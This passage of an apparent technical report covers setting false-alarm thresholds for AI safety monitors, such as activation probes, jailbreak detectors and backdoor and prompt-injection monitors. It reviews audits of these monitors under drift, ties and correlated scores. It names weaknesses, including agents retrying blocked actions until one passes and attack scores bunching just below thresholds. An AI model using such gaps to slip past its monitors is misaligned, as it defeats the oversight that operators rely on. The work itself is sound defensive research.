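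0.4% + w × 2.6% = 1%, so w = 0.23.

This calculation assumes the percentages are known. If the baseline is estimated, the company can add a random number between 0 and 1 to every score, both in the baseline and in deployment. This removes the ties, so the counting rule applies exactly. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the threshold is the fifth largest of the 1,000 adjusted scores. The monitor then flags every 9 and 10 and about one in 27 of the 8s.

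Random tie-breaking treats identical actions differently, which is hard to explain to a customer, and an agent that retries a blocked action may get it through. Breaking ties with additional information is better, such as ranking the 8s by an activation probe's score. This keeps the same false alarm limit and catches more attacks if the probe can help distinguish them from harmless actions that also scored 8. The company must choose the tie-breaking method before it scores the baseline.

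Rounding can create ties at the top of the scale. If a monitor stores probabilities to two decimals and 2% of benign cases score 1.00, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is also 1.00, and no score can exceed it. Storing the logit, log(s/(1 − s)), instead keeps these scores distinct. Otherwise the choice of scale doesn't affect counting, because the logit preserves the ranking, but a fitted curve can give a different threshold on each scale.

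### Fitting only the extreme tail

Extreme value theory offers a compromise. Instead of assuming a shape for the whole distribution, it approximates only the part above a high starting point u. For many distributions, the scores above u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so that

P(S > τ) ≈ ζ(1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where ζ is the share of benign cases above u, σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero an exponential one, and a negative ξ a tail with a fixed upper end. Solving for a false alarm rate α gives the threshold

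τ = u + (σ/ξ)((ζ/α)^ξ − 1).

Suppose the company has 1,000 benign scores, starts the tail at the 95th percentile and wants a 0.05% false alarm rate, so ζ/α = 100. The threshold is 2.5σ above u if ξ = −0.3, 4.6σ if ξ = 0 and 9.9σ if ξ = 0.3. With only 50 scores above u, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so the company can barely tell these cases apart. If the tail is exponential and the company estimates both ξ and σ, large-sample formulas put the middle 90% of actual false alarm rates between roughly 0.01% and 0.3%. Using the largest score as the threshold gives a range of 0.005% to 0.3% with no assumption about the tail. Fitting the curve lets the company target the rate it wants, but with hardly more precision than using the largest score.

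Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, use this approach to set thresholds beyond the largest observed score. They want a classifier that misses almost no members of a rare class, such as cancer patients, which is mathematically the same problem as building a monitor that flags almost no benign cases. They show that when the permitted error rate is far below 1/N, where N is the sample size, the confidence from counting is only about N times that rate. With 200 benign scores and a 0.05% limit, it is about 10%. Their own analysis, which they call an optimistic scenario, gives a guarantee only when the tail isn't heavy and approaches the Pareto form quickly. Lognormal data fail the second condition.

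Fitting a tail to AI scores can give misleading results. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted Pareto tails to toxicity scores for text from four language models. The scores were probabilities between 0 and 1 from a classifier called Detoxify. With 30,000 prompts per model and the tail starting at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ ran from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for three of the four models. The scores were bunched just below 1. After a logit transformation, with the tail starting at the 99th percentile, the curve passed the test for all four models and the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0, meaning light tails. A heavy-tailed curve has no upper end, so for a low enough limit it would put the threshold above 1, the highest possible score.

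A fit can also pass the test and still give a poor estimate of ξ. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and every fit passed. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou therefore requires at least 500 scores above u, a passed goodness-of-fit test, and an estimate of ξ that changes by less than 0.05 when u moves by two percentiles. These rules are for comparing the tails of different models, but they suggest how much data a dependable fit needs. With u at the 95th percentile, getting 500 scores above it requires 10,000 cases, while counting can certify a 0.05% limit with 5,990. Counting would need more than 10,000 cases only for limits below about 0.03%.

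*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) describes an extreme-value threshold as "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee" and recommends validating it on held-out data. To certify a 0.05% false-alarm limit this way at 95% confidence, the company would need 5,990 fresh benign cases without a single alarm, which is as many as it would need to set the threshold by counting.

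### When a fitted curve is defensible

Fitting a curve makes most sense when the company has few benign scores but has tested the same family of curves on plenty of similar data. Suppose it updates its monitor and has 200 new benign scores, along with 20,000 from the previous version. It can draw 200 old scores at random, fit a normal curve to their logits, set a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence, and count how many of the remaining 19,800 scores exceed it. If it repeats this many times and about 5% of the thresholds give a false alarm rate above 1%, the normal curve works for the old scores. The company still has to assume that the update has not changed the shape of the tail.

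If that assumption holds, fitting a curve needs much less data than counting. With 200 scores, the threshold is 2.57 sample standard deviations above the mean. If bad actions score three standard deviations higher on average, this threshold catches about 67% of them, roughly what counting achieves with 1,000 scores. But if the fitted values were lognormal, as in the earlier example, the same multiplier would give a false alarm rate of about 2.4%, even if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

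Without similar data, the company has to judge the curve from the baseline itself. In *Normal, parametric and nonparametric control charts, a data driven choice*, Albers, Kallenberg and Nurdiati (2003) propose a chart that estimates the model error and, when the error is too large, switches from a normal curve to a broader family or a nonparametric limit. It performed very well in their simulations under a wide variety of distributions. But small samples contain little information about the tail. Goedhart and colleagues observe that a normal fit helps most when baselines are small and limits are low, but that departures from normality are also hardest to detect and most damaging in those cases.

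So if a company has promised to stay within a false alarm limit and hasn't checked that a family of curves fits the tail, it should count the tail instead, even if that means collecting more benign cases or accepting a looser limit.

To detect a lasting shift rather than single bad actions, an operator can plot the minimum of each group of observations, as Albers and Kallenberg suggest in *Alternative Shewhart-type charts for grouped observations*. The chart then raises an alarm only when every score in a group exceeds the threshold. For groups of three independent scores and a 0.1% false alarm rate per group, the operator can set the threshold so that each benign score has a 10% chance of exceeding it, because 0.1³ = 0.001. Counting can certify a 10% limit at 95% confidence with 29 benign cases, compared with 2,995 for a 0.1% limit on single scores. The chart can't detect a lone bad action,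 because the ordinary scores in its group keep the minimum low.

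## What counts as one opportunity for a false alarm

The company's third premise is that it counts false alarms in the same unit it acts on when an alarm is raised. Suppose its coding agent takes 100,000 harmless actions a day, in 2,500 tasks of 40 actions each, and the probe's threshold is correctly set to flag 1% of harmless actions. The probe then raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a reviewer reads each flagged action separately, there are 1,000 reviews to do, as planned. But if an alarm suspends the whole task, the harm depends on how many tasks are suspended, which the 1% rate doesn't determine. If the actions' scores are independent, the alarms fall on about 830 tasks, a third of the total. If the alarms all come from a few unusual tasks in which every action scores above the threshold, they fall on only 25.

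The alarm unit is whatever the operator has to deal with when an alarm is false, such as a message, a task or a whole agent run. The company has to choose the unit before collecting a baseline, because the unit determines what the baseline must contain.

### How false alarms compound

Suppose a harmless task contains n checks, each with false alarm probability p. If the checks are independent, the false alarm rate per task is the same as the chance of a false alarm within n cases:

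R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Checks per task | 1% per check, independent | 5% per check, independent | 5% per check, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 5% to 25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 5% to 50% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5% to 100% |

If each task has n checks, each with false-alarm rate p, the rate per task can lie anywhere between p and the smaller of 1 and np unless we assume something about how the checks depend on each other. It equals p when all the checks raise alarms on the same tasks, and np when no task gets more than one alarm. Gao therefore treats using a per-check rate as estimating the wrong quantity. A larger sample of single checks gives a more precise estimate of p but doesn't narrow the range for the per-task rate.

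Running several monitors on the same task raises the false alarm rate in the same way. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors for robots, one that judges the current camera image and one that predicts the outcome of the robot's next movements, and counts an alarm from either. If each has a false alarm rate of at most α per run, the pair's rate can reach 2α. In one test with α = 15%, the two monitors separately flagged 14 and 13 of 75 successful runs, and together they flagged 21, or 28%. With a different robot model, the pair flagged only 3 of 90.

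### Calibrating on each task's highest score

A monitor raises at least one alarm during a task exactly when the task's highest score exceeds the threshold. The company can therefore run the probe on a set of benign tasks, keep only the highest score from each, and apply the counting rule to those scores. The resulting limit applies to tasks and requires them to be independent draws from the same population, but the scores within a task can depend on one another in any way.

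*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to flag agent runs that are heading for a wrong answer. Its guarantee covers runs of varying length.

The drawback is a smaller baseline, because its size is now the number of tasks rather than actions. At 40 actions per task, a company with 1,000 harmless actions has only 25 tasks, and the lowest limit it can certify at 95% confidence is 11.3% of tasks. Certifying a 1% limit takes 299 tasks, or nearly 12,000 actions.

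Measuring the false alarm rate per action instead of per task wouldn't reduce the data needed. To keep the rate at 1% per task over 40 independent actions, the company needs a rate of about 0.025% per action, and certifying that also takes nearly 12,000 actions. The smaller baseline seemed sufficient only because it was checked against a looser limit.

The Bonferroni method also controls the rate per task, by dividing the limit equally among the checks. It is valid under any dependence between checks, but it leaves part of the limit unused when alarms overlap. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared it with calibration on maxima. Their monitor watches an image generator over 18 steps for signs that the finished image will copy a training example. They tested two kinds of score, with a target of false alarms on at most 5% of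 harmless images.

| | Limit divided among steps | Highest score per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmless images needed | 359 | 19 |
| False alarm rate, first score | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| False alarm rate, second score | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Both methods detected over 99% of the copied images, but calibrating on maxima raised the alarm earlier, especially with the second score. Jing and colleagues attribute the unused part of the limit to strong dependence between neighbouring steps. The minimum of 19 images guarantees the 5% limit only on average over baselines, and guaranteeing it with 95% confidence requires 59 images.

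A limit on the share of tasks flagged also applies only to the average over long and short tasks. Suppose half the tasks have 10 actions, half have 100, and scores are independent across actions. A threshold that flags 1% of all tasks then flags about 0.2% of the short ones and 1.8% of the long ones. A customer who mostly gives the agent long tasks will see nearly twice the 1% rate.

Using each run's maximum score also makes ties a bigger problem, because a harmless run that reaches the top score even once can help push the threshold above it. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set a 10% per-run limit on false alarms for monitors that sort an agent's progress into a few risk levels. In 25 of 48 experiments, the monitor raised no alarm on any test run because too many successful calibration runs had reached the highest level. On the benchmark with the best results, one setting caught 83.7% of failures,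 with false alarms on 8.8% of successful runs.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao tested whether activation probes that rank cases well also work as alarms once the threshold has to meet a limit per unit. The audit covered four settings:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Benign calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input involves high stakes | One input | 69 |
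| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out instructions planted in a tool's output | One security case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 |

In each setting, Gao compared an activation probe, a monitor that used only visible information such as the text, and a combination of the two. He set thresholds by the counting rule at 95% confidence, for false alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and fixed them before scoring the test cases. He also required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits.

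The usual summary of how well a monitor ranks cases is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The main activation probes produced these results:

| Setting | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms / detected | 10% limit: false alarms / detected |
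|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.94 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| LASR | 0.93 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 0.80 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

Adding the visible information raised detection on Models Under Pressure to 64.2% and 74.2%, still below 80%. No monitor in any setting met all of Gao's conditions for a valid alarm, but the reasons differed.

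In ST-WebAgentBench, the baseline was too small to certify a threshold. Certification takes 59 benign units for a 5% false alarm limit and 29 for a 10% limit, and Gao had 23. Counting actions instead of units would have hidden the shortage, since the test set alone contained 2,237 scored actions. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, so its false alarm rate was zero, which Gao rightly doesn't count as a success.

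LASR had enough calibration data to show how much the statistical guarantee reduced detection. An uncorrected 10% threshold for the activation probe detected 81.3% of refusals but raised false alarms on 11.4% of the other requests. The certified threshold detected 77.8%, with false alarms on 8.7%. At the 5% limit, even the uncorrected threshold detected only about 75%. A larger baseline alone would probably not have brought detection to 80%, because the scores of refusals and other requests overlapped too much.

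The AgentDojo monitors exceeded their 10% limit even though Gao had calibrated them on the right unit. The activation probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), and the other two monitors each did so on 15 (20.0%). Chance variation in the baseline is unlikely to explain so large an excess, which suggests that the calibration and test cases differed. False alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of these cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging tool Slack.

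A secondary AgentDojo probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. It detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at the 5% limit, and four at the 10% limit. AUROC measures ranking across all the scores, but the detection rate at these limits depends only on how many bad cases score above nearly all the benign ones. Gao also computed the AUROC over single attempts and the detection rate over cases, so the two figures use different units.

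A probe with a higher AUROC can make a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe to separate the highest scores. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original probe, but at the 10% limit it detected 81.1% instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results before this test, and a version trained for the 5% limit did worse than the original.

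The audit's main limitation is that each AgentDojo unit consists of ten attempts at the same case, not a single deployment run. Gao used the highest score among the safe attempts to count false alarms and the highest among the unsafe attempts to count detections, so the 31 cases with both kinds of attempt appear in both counts. This scoring might suit a system that retries a task up to ten times, but not one that stops at the first alarm, and most agents run a task once.

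Gao regrouped the same scores to see how much the number of attempts mattered, setting new thresholds each time. For the text-based monitor, the results were:

| Attempts per case | Detected at 5% limit | False alarms at 10% limit | Detected at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7% | 8.8% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 12.7% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 12.1% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

The single-attempt row uses only 14 unsafe cases and one of ten possible choices of attempt. Across all ten choices, detection at the 10% limit ranged from 4.8% to 94.4%. The audit therefore gives no usable estimate of how these monitors would perform on an ordinary run.

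The audit has other limits. There were 38 unsafe AgentDojo cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance, and the agent tests used one layer of one model. He analysed the other two settings after seeing earlier results, and 207 of LASR's 969 test requests also appeared in its training data, though detection rates were similar on the 762 unseen requests. He didn't measure what reviews or blocked actions cost. The audit is good evidence that a high AUROC doesn't establish that an alarm is usable, but it can't show how often activation probes fail in deployment. Gao notes that the probes improved detection substantially in two of the four settings.

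### Correlated scores in the baseline

Scores from the same task usually resemble each other, so a baseline of single actions contains less information than the same number of independent scores. As an extreme case, suppose the company's 1,000 baseline actions come from 25 tasks, and all 40 actions in a task have the same score. The counting rule, applied to actions, sets the threshold at the fifth largest score. If the scores were independent, the chance that the false alarm rate exceeds 1% would be 2.9%. But the five largest scores all come from one task, so the threshold is the largest of only 25 independent values, and the actual chance is 0.99²⁵, or 78%.

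Industrial statisticians study a milder form of this problem under the name of autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values in a series. *Phase I control chart for individual autocorrelated data* (2023) notes that rapid automatic measurement often produces autocorrelation, and that ignoring it can increase false alarms and weaken detection. A common model is the first-order autoregressive process,

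Xₜ = ρXₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Xₜ is the deviation from the mean at time t, ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values, and the εₜ are independent random errors.

Positive autocorrelation (ρ > 0) has two opposing effects on the average run length (ARL). It makes false alarms cluster, which lengthens the wait for the first one, so a three-sigma chart has an ARL above the usual 370 when the mean and standard deviation are known. But it also makes estimated limits less accurate. At ρ = 0.8, 100 measurements estimate the mean about as precisely as 11 independent ones. Their standard deviation also tends to be too small, because neighbouring values lie close together, and this narrows the limits and shortens the ARL.

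Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, simulated the combined effect on charts of single measurements. They wanted at most 10% of baselines to give an ARL below 370. They compared Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap, which assumes independent data, with a new version that estimates ρ and generates artificial baselines with that correlation.

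| ρ | Baseline measurements | Below target, independence assumed | Below target, correlation modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 15.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 35.1% | 16.0% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 8.4% | 10.7% |

With 100 strongly correlated measurements, estimation error has the larger effect, and even the new method misses its target. With 1,000, the estimates are accurate enough that the longer waits have the larger effect, so the method that assumes independence becomes slightly too cautious.

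The new method still requires the right error distribution. When the ARL calculation assumed normal errors but the errors followed a t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, which is very close to normal, about a third of the baselines missed the target. The share returned to 10% when Weiß and colleagues calculated the ARL by simulation from the observed errors.

A company that calibrates on each task's maximum score doesn't have to model the correlation within tasks. This doesn't help if the tasks are related to each other, for example because 200 of 300 baseline tasks come from one customer's code. The company then needs more customers in the baseline, and it should count customers as the independent units if it wants a limit that holds for new customers. An agent that runs continuously has no natural tasks, so its operator must either model the correlation or divide the record into blocks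 long enough to be nearly independent.

### Thresholds that vary within a run

The scores of harmless actions can also change systematically during a task. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions to read files, which score 0 on average, and 20 to run commands, which score 2 on average. The scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a bad action scores three points above the average for its phase. The company will accept false alarms on 1% of tasks.

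| Threshold | Bad actions caught while reading | Bad actions caught while running commands |
|---|---|---|
| 5.29 throughout | 1% | 39% |
| 3.48 while reading, 5.48 while running commands | 32% | 32% |

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the phase when the agent runs commands, which makes the monitor almost useless while the agent reads files. Varying the threshold greatly improves detection during file reading and makes it slightly worse during commands.

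The simplest way to vary it is to take a separate percentile of the benign scores at each point in the run. This pointwise method controls the false alarm rate at each point but not over the whole run, so false alarms compound. Liu and colleagues compared it with a method that calibrates the whole run:

1. From some of the successful runs, estimate the average score μⱼ at each point j and a scale mⱼ for how much scores vary there.
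2. For each of the remaining successful runs, find the largest value of (sⱼ − μⱼ)/mⱼ, where sⱼ is the run's score at point j.
3. Take a percentile q of these largest values, and set the threshold at μⱼ + q·mⱼ.

The threshold follows the normal course of a run, but a single number, q, sets its overall strictness. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on robot runs and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. For one robot model, the pointwise method scored 0.62 and the whole-run method 0.74. For another, they scored 0.79 and 0.84. The pointwise method raised alarms earlier, partly because its thresholds were looser. Neither method, as tested, has a formal guarantee, because Liu and colleagues used uncorrected percentiles. To get one, an operator could apply the counting rule to the values in step 2.

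A threshold that depends on progress through a run is also hard to apply in practice, because the run's length isn't known in advance. Liu and colleagues used the average length of successful runs as a reference, which will misplace the threshold for unusually slow runs. An agent monitor could instead base the threshold on something observable, such as which tool the agent is calling.

A constant threshold may still be good enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied one to the step-by-step scores of mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, limiting the chance of any alarm during a safe output. On the mathematical solutions, it caught about as many errors as the version of E-valuator with a comparable guarantee, and it raised the alarm earlier. It also did not need to learn a separate model for each step, as E-valuator does. The paper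 still lists as a limitation that the method does not take time into account, and suggests separate thresholds for each step as future work.

### When an alarm changes later scores

Some monitors compare each new case with earlier cases that they accepted. The threshold then affects later scores because it determines which cases enter the comparison. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes such a monitor for an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. The monitor checks each estimate of an engine's remaining life against the last k estimates it accepted for that engine, and refers the case to a person if the new estimate is too inconsistent with them.

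The threshold was first set from individual estimates, with the aim of referring 5% of clean cases. On 100 simulated aircraft engines with k = 5, the running monitor referred 14.0%. For the worst-affected tenth of the engines, it referred at least a third of the cases. When the monitor rejected an estimate, it left that estimate out of the history, so it judged the next ones against outdated values and often rejected them too. Compounding didn't cause the excess, since the 5% target was also a share of individual cases.

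To correct this, they replayed the complete monitor on each clean engine's record at a range of thresholds and measured the share of cases it referred. They then chose the lowest threshold for which the average share, with a small correction for sample size, stayed within 5% at that threshold and all higher ones. The thresholds rose by 40% to 44%, and the share of cases referred fell to 3.4%. With k = 30, the longer history made the monitor less sensitive to a single rejection, and it referred only 2.7% of cases at the original threshold.

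The higher thresholds also made attacks harder to detect. In simulated fleets that ran until the engines failed, the correction reduced referrals of clean cases from 9.8% to 3.3%. But the share of healthy cases in which an attacker could trigger needless maintenance without detection rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

This method limits the average share of an engine's cases that the monitor refers, not the chance that an engine has any false alarm. An operator who takes an engine out of service at the first alarm needs to limit that chance, which is easier to calibrate here. The monitor has accepted every estimate until the first alarm, so the operator can score each clean record with all its estimates included and use its highest score. Both methods count whole engine records. Arunkumar and colleagues needed at least 19 records for a 5% average referral rate and at least 99 for 1%. They had only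 50 for each calibration, so they couldn't set a working threshold at 1%.

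## When deployment traffic differs from the evaluation data

The company's fourth premise is that benign scores in deployment have the same distribution as the baseline scores. The counting rule and the bootstrap both depend on this. If it is false, they give an accurate threshold for the baseline traffic instead of the deployment traffic, and a larger baseline doesn't help.

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed, and their average rises by half a standard deviation after the company measures its baseline, perhaps because customers bring harder tasks. A threshold that would have flagged exactly 1% of benign actions before the rise now flags 3.4%, or 3,400 a day instead of 1,000. The next table combines this drift with the sampling error of a percentile threshold meant to flag 1%.

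| Baseline scores | Middle 90% of rates, no drift | Middle 90% of rates after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.18% to 2.35% | 0.8% to 6.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.66% to 1.39% | 2.4% to 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 2.9% to 3.9% |
| Unlimited | 1.0% | 3.4% |

More baseline data narrows the range of false alarm rates around 3.4%, but doesn't correct for the drift. The exceedance criterion's safety margin doesn't cover the drift either. With 1,000 baseline scores, the counting rule sets a threshold with an average false alarm rate of 0.5%, and the same drift raises that rate to 1.9%.

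### Why drift matters more at low false alarm rates

A given shift in the scores changes a low false alarm rate by a larger factor than a high one. An estimation error has the same effect when the operator fits a normal curve.

| Intended rate | After a rise of half a standard deviation | Multiple | After a fall of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 0.24% |
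| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 | 0.017% |
| 0.05% | 0.26% | 5.3 | 0.008% |

A monitor tested at a 5% limit can look fairly robust to drift even though it would fail badly at the limit its operator needs.

Drift can affect only some of the scores. Suppose 2% of benign actions start to come from a new tool, and half of those score above the threshold. This raises a 1% false alarm rate to about 2%, which a review team might be able to handle. But it raises a 0.05% rate to about 1.05%. At 100,000 benign actions a day, a team with capacity for 50 reviews would then receive about 1,050 false alarms.

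When benign scores fall, the monitor raises fewer false alarms, which can look like an improvement even if it is also catching fewer bad actions. After a fall of half a standard deviation, the 1% threshold raises about 240 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Whatever lowered the benign scores may also have lowered the scores of bad actions. If bad actions used to score three standard deviations above benign ones and have fallen by the same amount, the detection rate drops from 75% to 57%.

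### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues use the name calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false alarm rate on benign traffic other than the sample that set it. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this for five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors use the model's internal computation:

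- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients (how the model's parameters would change in response to it) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states.
- A linear probe classifies the activations at one layer.

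The fifth, windowed perplexity, reads only the text and measures how improbable its most unusual stretches are.

They set each threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the rate on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote. On held-out Dolly prompts, MTK's rate stayed near 5%. On ToxicChat, the rates were:

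| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The same thresholds produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 cases on WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts. Removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the result. However, WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically.

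The small size of the Dolly calibration sample doesn't explain the higher false alarm rate either. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small ToxicChat samples, the false alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than thresholds from Dolly did, though not perfectly.

Recalibrating the detectors on about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell. The figures below are for the linear probe, averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

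| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected with the Dolly threshold | 95.4% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Detected with the ToxicChat threshold | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |

The probe's higher detection rates came with false alarms on 12% to 20% of real users' prompts. It never achieved those rates at a 5% false-alarm limit, so recalibration is not to blame for the loss. After recalibration, MTK's average detection rate was between 55% and 74%. At a 1% limit, no detector that used the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

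Averages also hide how sharply detection can depend on the threshold. One attack family adds a specially constructed suffix to the prompt. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The prompts in this family share one underlying request, and their scores bunch together just below the recalibrated threshold. When scores bunch like this, a small error in the threshold can determine whether the monitor catches nearly all of the attacks or very few.

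HiddenDetect on Mistral shows the opposite mismatch. The Dolly threshold was too strict for real users, with false alarms on only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts and 1.6% of WildChat prompts. Recalibration raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still very poor.

ToxicChat is not the traffic of any particular company, so the exact rates may not carry over to another product. The experiment also used published attacks, from attackers who didn't adapt to the detector. It is still strong evidence against calibrating on curated prompts, because the problem appeared across detectors of quite different designs.

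### Telling bad luck from a mismatch

A high false alarm rate in deployment could still come from an unlucky baseline sample. The company can check this by scoring n benign deployment cases and counting the number K that exceed the threshold. If the threshold is the r-th largest of m baseline scores, and the new cases come from the same distribution as the baseline, K follows a beta-binomial distribution.

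Its tail has a simple derivation. Put all m + n scores in one ranking. At least k new cases exceed the threshold exactly when the top k + r − 1 places contain at most r − 1 baseline scores. If baseline and deployment match, every arrangement of old and new scores is equally likely, so

P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(m, j) C(n, k + r − 1 − j) / C(m + n, k + r − 1), summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1.

For Tehabsim and colleagues' experiment, m = 200 and n = 500. Their detectors flag scores above the empirical 95th percentile, which ten of the 200 scores exceed, so r = 11. The average rate is then 11/201, or 5.5%, and the chances of higher counts are:

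| False alarms among 500 new cases | Rate | Chance if the traffic matches |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or more | 6.8% | 24% |
| 45 or more | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 58 or more | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| 118 or more | 23.6% | Less than one in a million |

The lowest count with a chance below 5% is 45, which agrees with the paper's bound of about 9%. Sixteen of the twenty ToxicChat results exceed that bound, and Tehabsim and colleagues report that most remain too high after correcting for the number of comparisons. MTK's lowest rate, 11.6%, would occur by chance about once in 240 experiments.

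An ordinary binomial test, which treats the 5% as exact, would raise suspicion at 34 false alarms, but a sound baseline of 200 cases produces that many about a quarter of the time. At a 1% limit, the binomial and Beta-binomial tests differ even more in relative terms. With the second largest of 200 scores as the threshold, the Beta-binomial test indicates a mismatch at 14 false alarms in 500 cases, and the binomial test does so at ten.

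Because the check is this cautious, it can miss real drift when the baseline is small. If benign scores have risen by half a standard deviation, the check detects the change about nine times in ten at the 5% limit but only about half the time at the 1% limit. Collecting more deployment cases helps only to a point. Even with an unlimited number, an alarm rate of 8.3% at the 5% limit could still be due to estimation error from the 200-case baseline. With 2,000 baseline scores and 500 new ones, the check signals drift when the alarm rate reaches about 7%.

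Operators should also check for false-alarm counts that are too low. In the 5% example, luck alone would produce 12 or fewer false alarms in 500 cases about 4% of the time. HiddenDetect had only eight on WildChat with Mistral. A count that low would occur by luck less than 1% of the time, so the threshold was probably too strict for that traffic.

### Sources of mismatch

Deployment traffic can differ from the evaluation data partly because people who assemble a benign test set tend to choose clear requests in ordinary language, whereas real users paste fragments, make mistakes, and ask odd or crude but harmless questions. For example, prompts from the Dolly dataset received lower suspicion scores than real users' prompts.

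Another cause is calibrating on the monitor's own training data. Training lowers the scores of benign training cases more than those of new benign cases. A probe that reads 4,096 activations can usually separate 1,600 training examples perfectly, even if it has learned little that applies to new ones. A threshold just above its benign training scores would then be far too low. Tehabsim and colleagues removed from the calibration set the prompts that MTK already used as references, but other Dolly prompts remained among the references and in the probe's training data. This may have worsened the mismatch for MTK and the probe. It can't fully explain the mismatch, because windowed perplexity, which learns from no such examples, also exceeded its limit on every model.

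An update to the AI system can shift the monitor's scores even if users' behaviour stays the same. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates. The monitor uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model, in which a small draft model proposes words and the large model accepts or rejects them. An activated backdoor usually makes the large model reject more proposals, so an unusually low acceptance rate is suspicious. In one experiment with the same large model, the acceptance rate on harmless queries averaged about 0.66 with the original draft model and about 0.75 with a fine-tuned one. A threshold set with one draft model would be wrong for the other. Wen and colleagues advise operators to keep the draft model at a fixed version so that it doesn't change unnoticed.

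The average acceptance rate on harmless queries also depends on the kind of work. With the models unchanged, it ranged from about 0.68 for summarising news articles to 0.83 for school mathematics. A threshold set on mathematics would be too high for summaries, whose lower acceptance rates would trigger extra false alarms. Within each kind of work, the monitor still separated backdoored queries from harmless ones well, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Wen and colleagues therefore conclude that the threshold needs to be set on representative traffic, but that the detector doesn't need replacing for every task.

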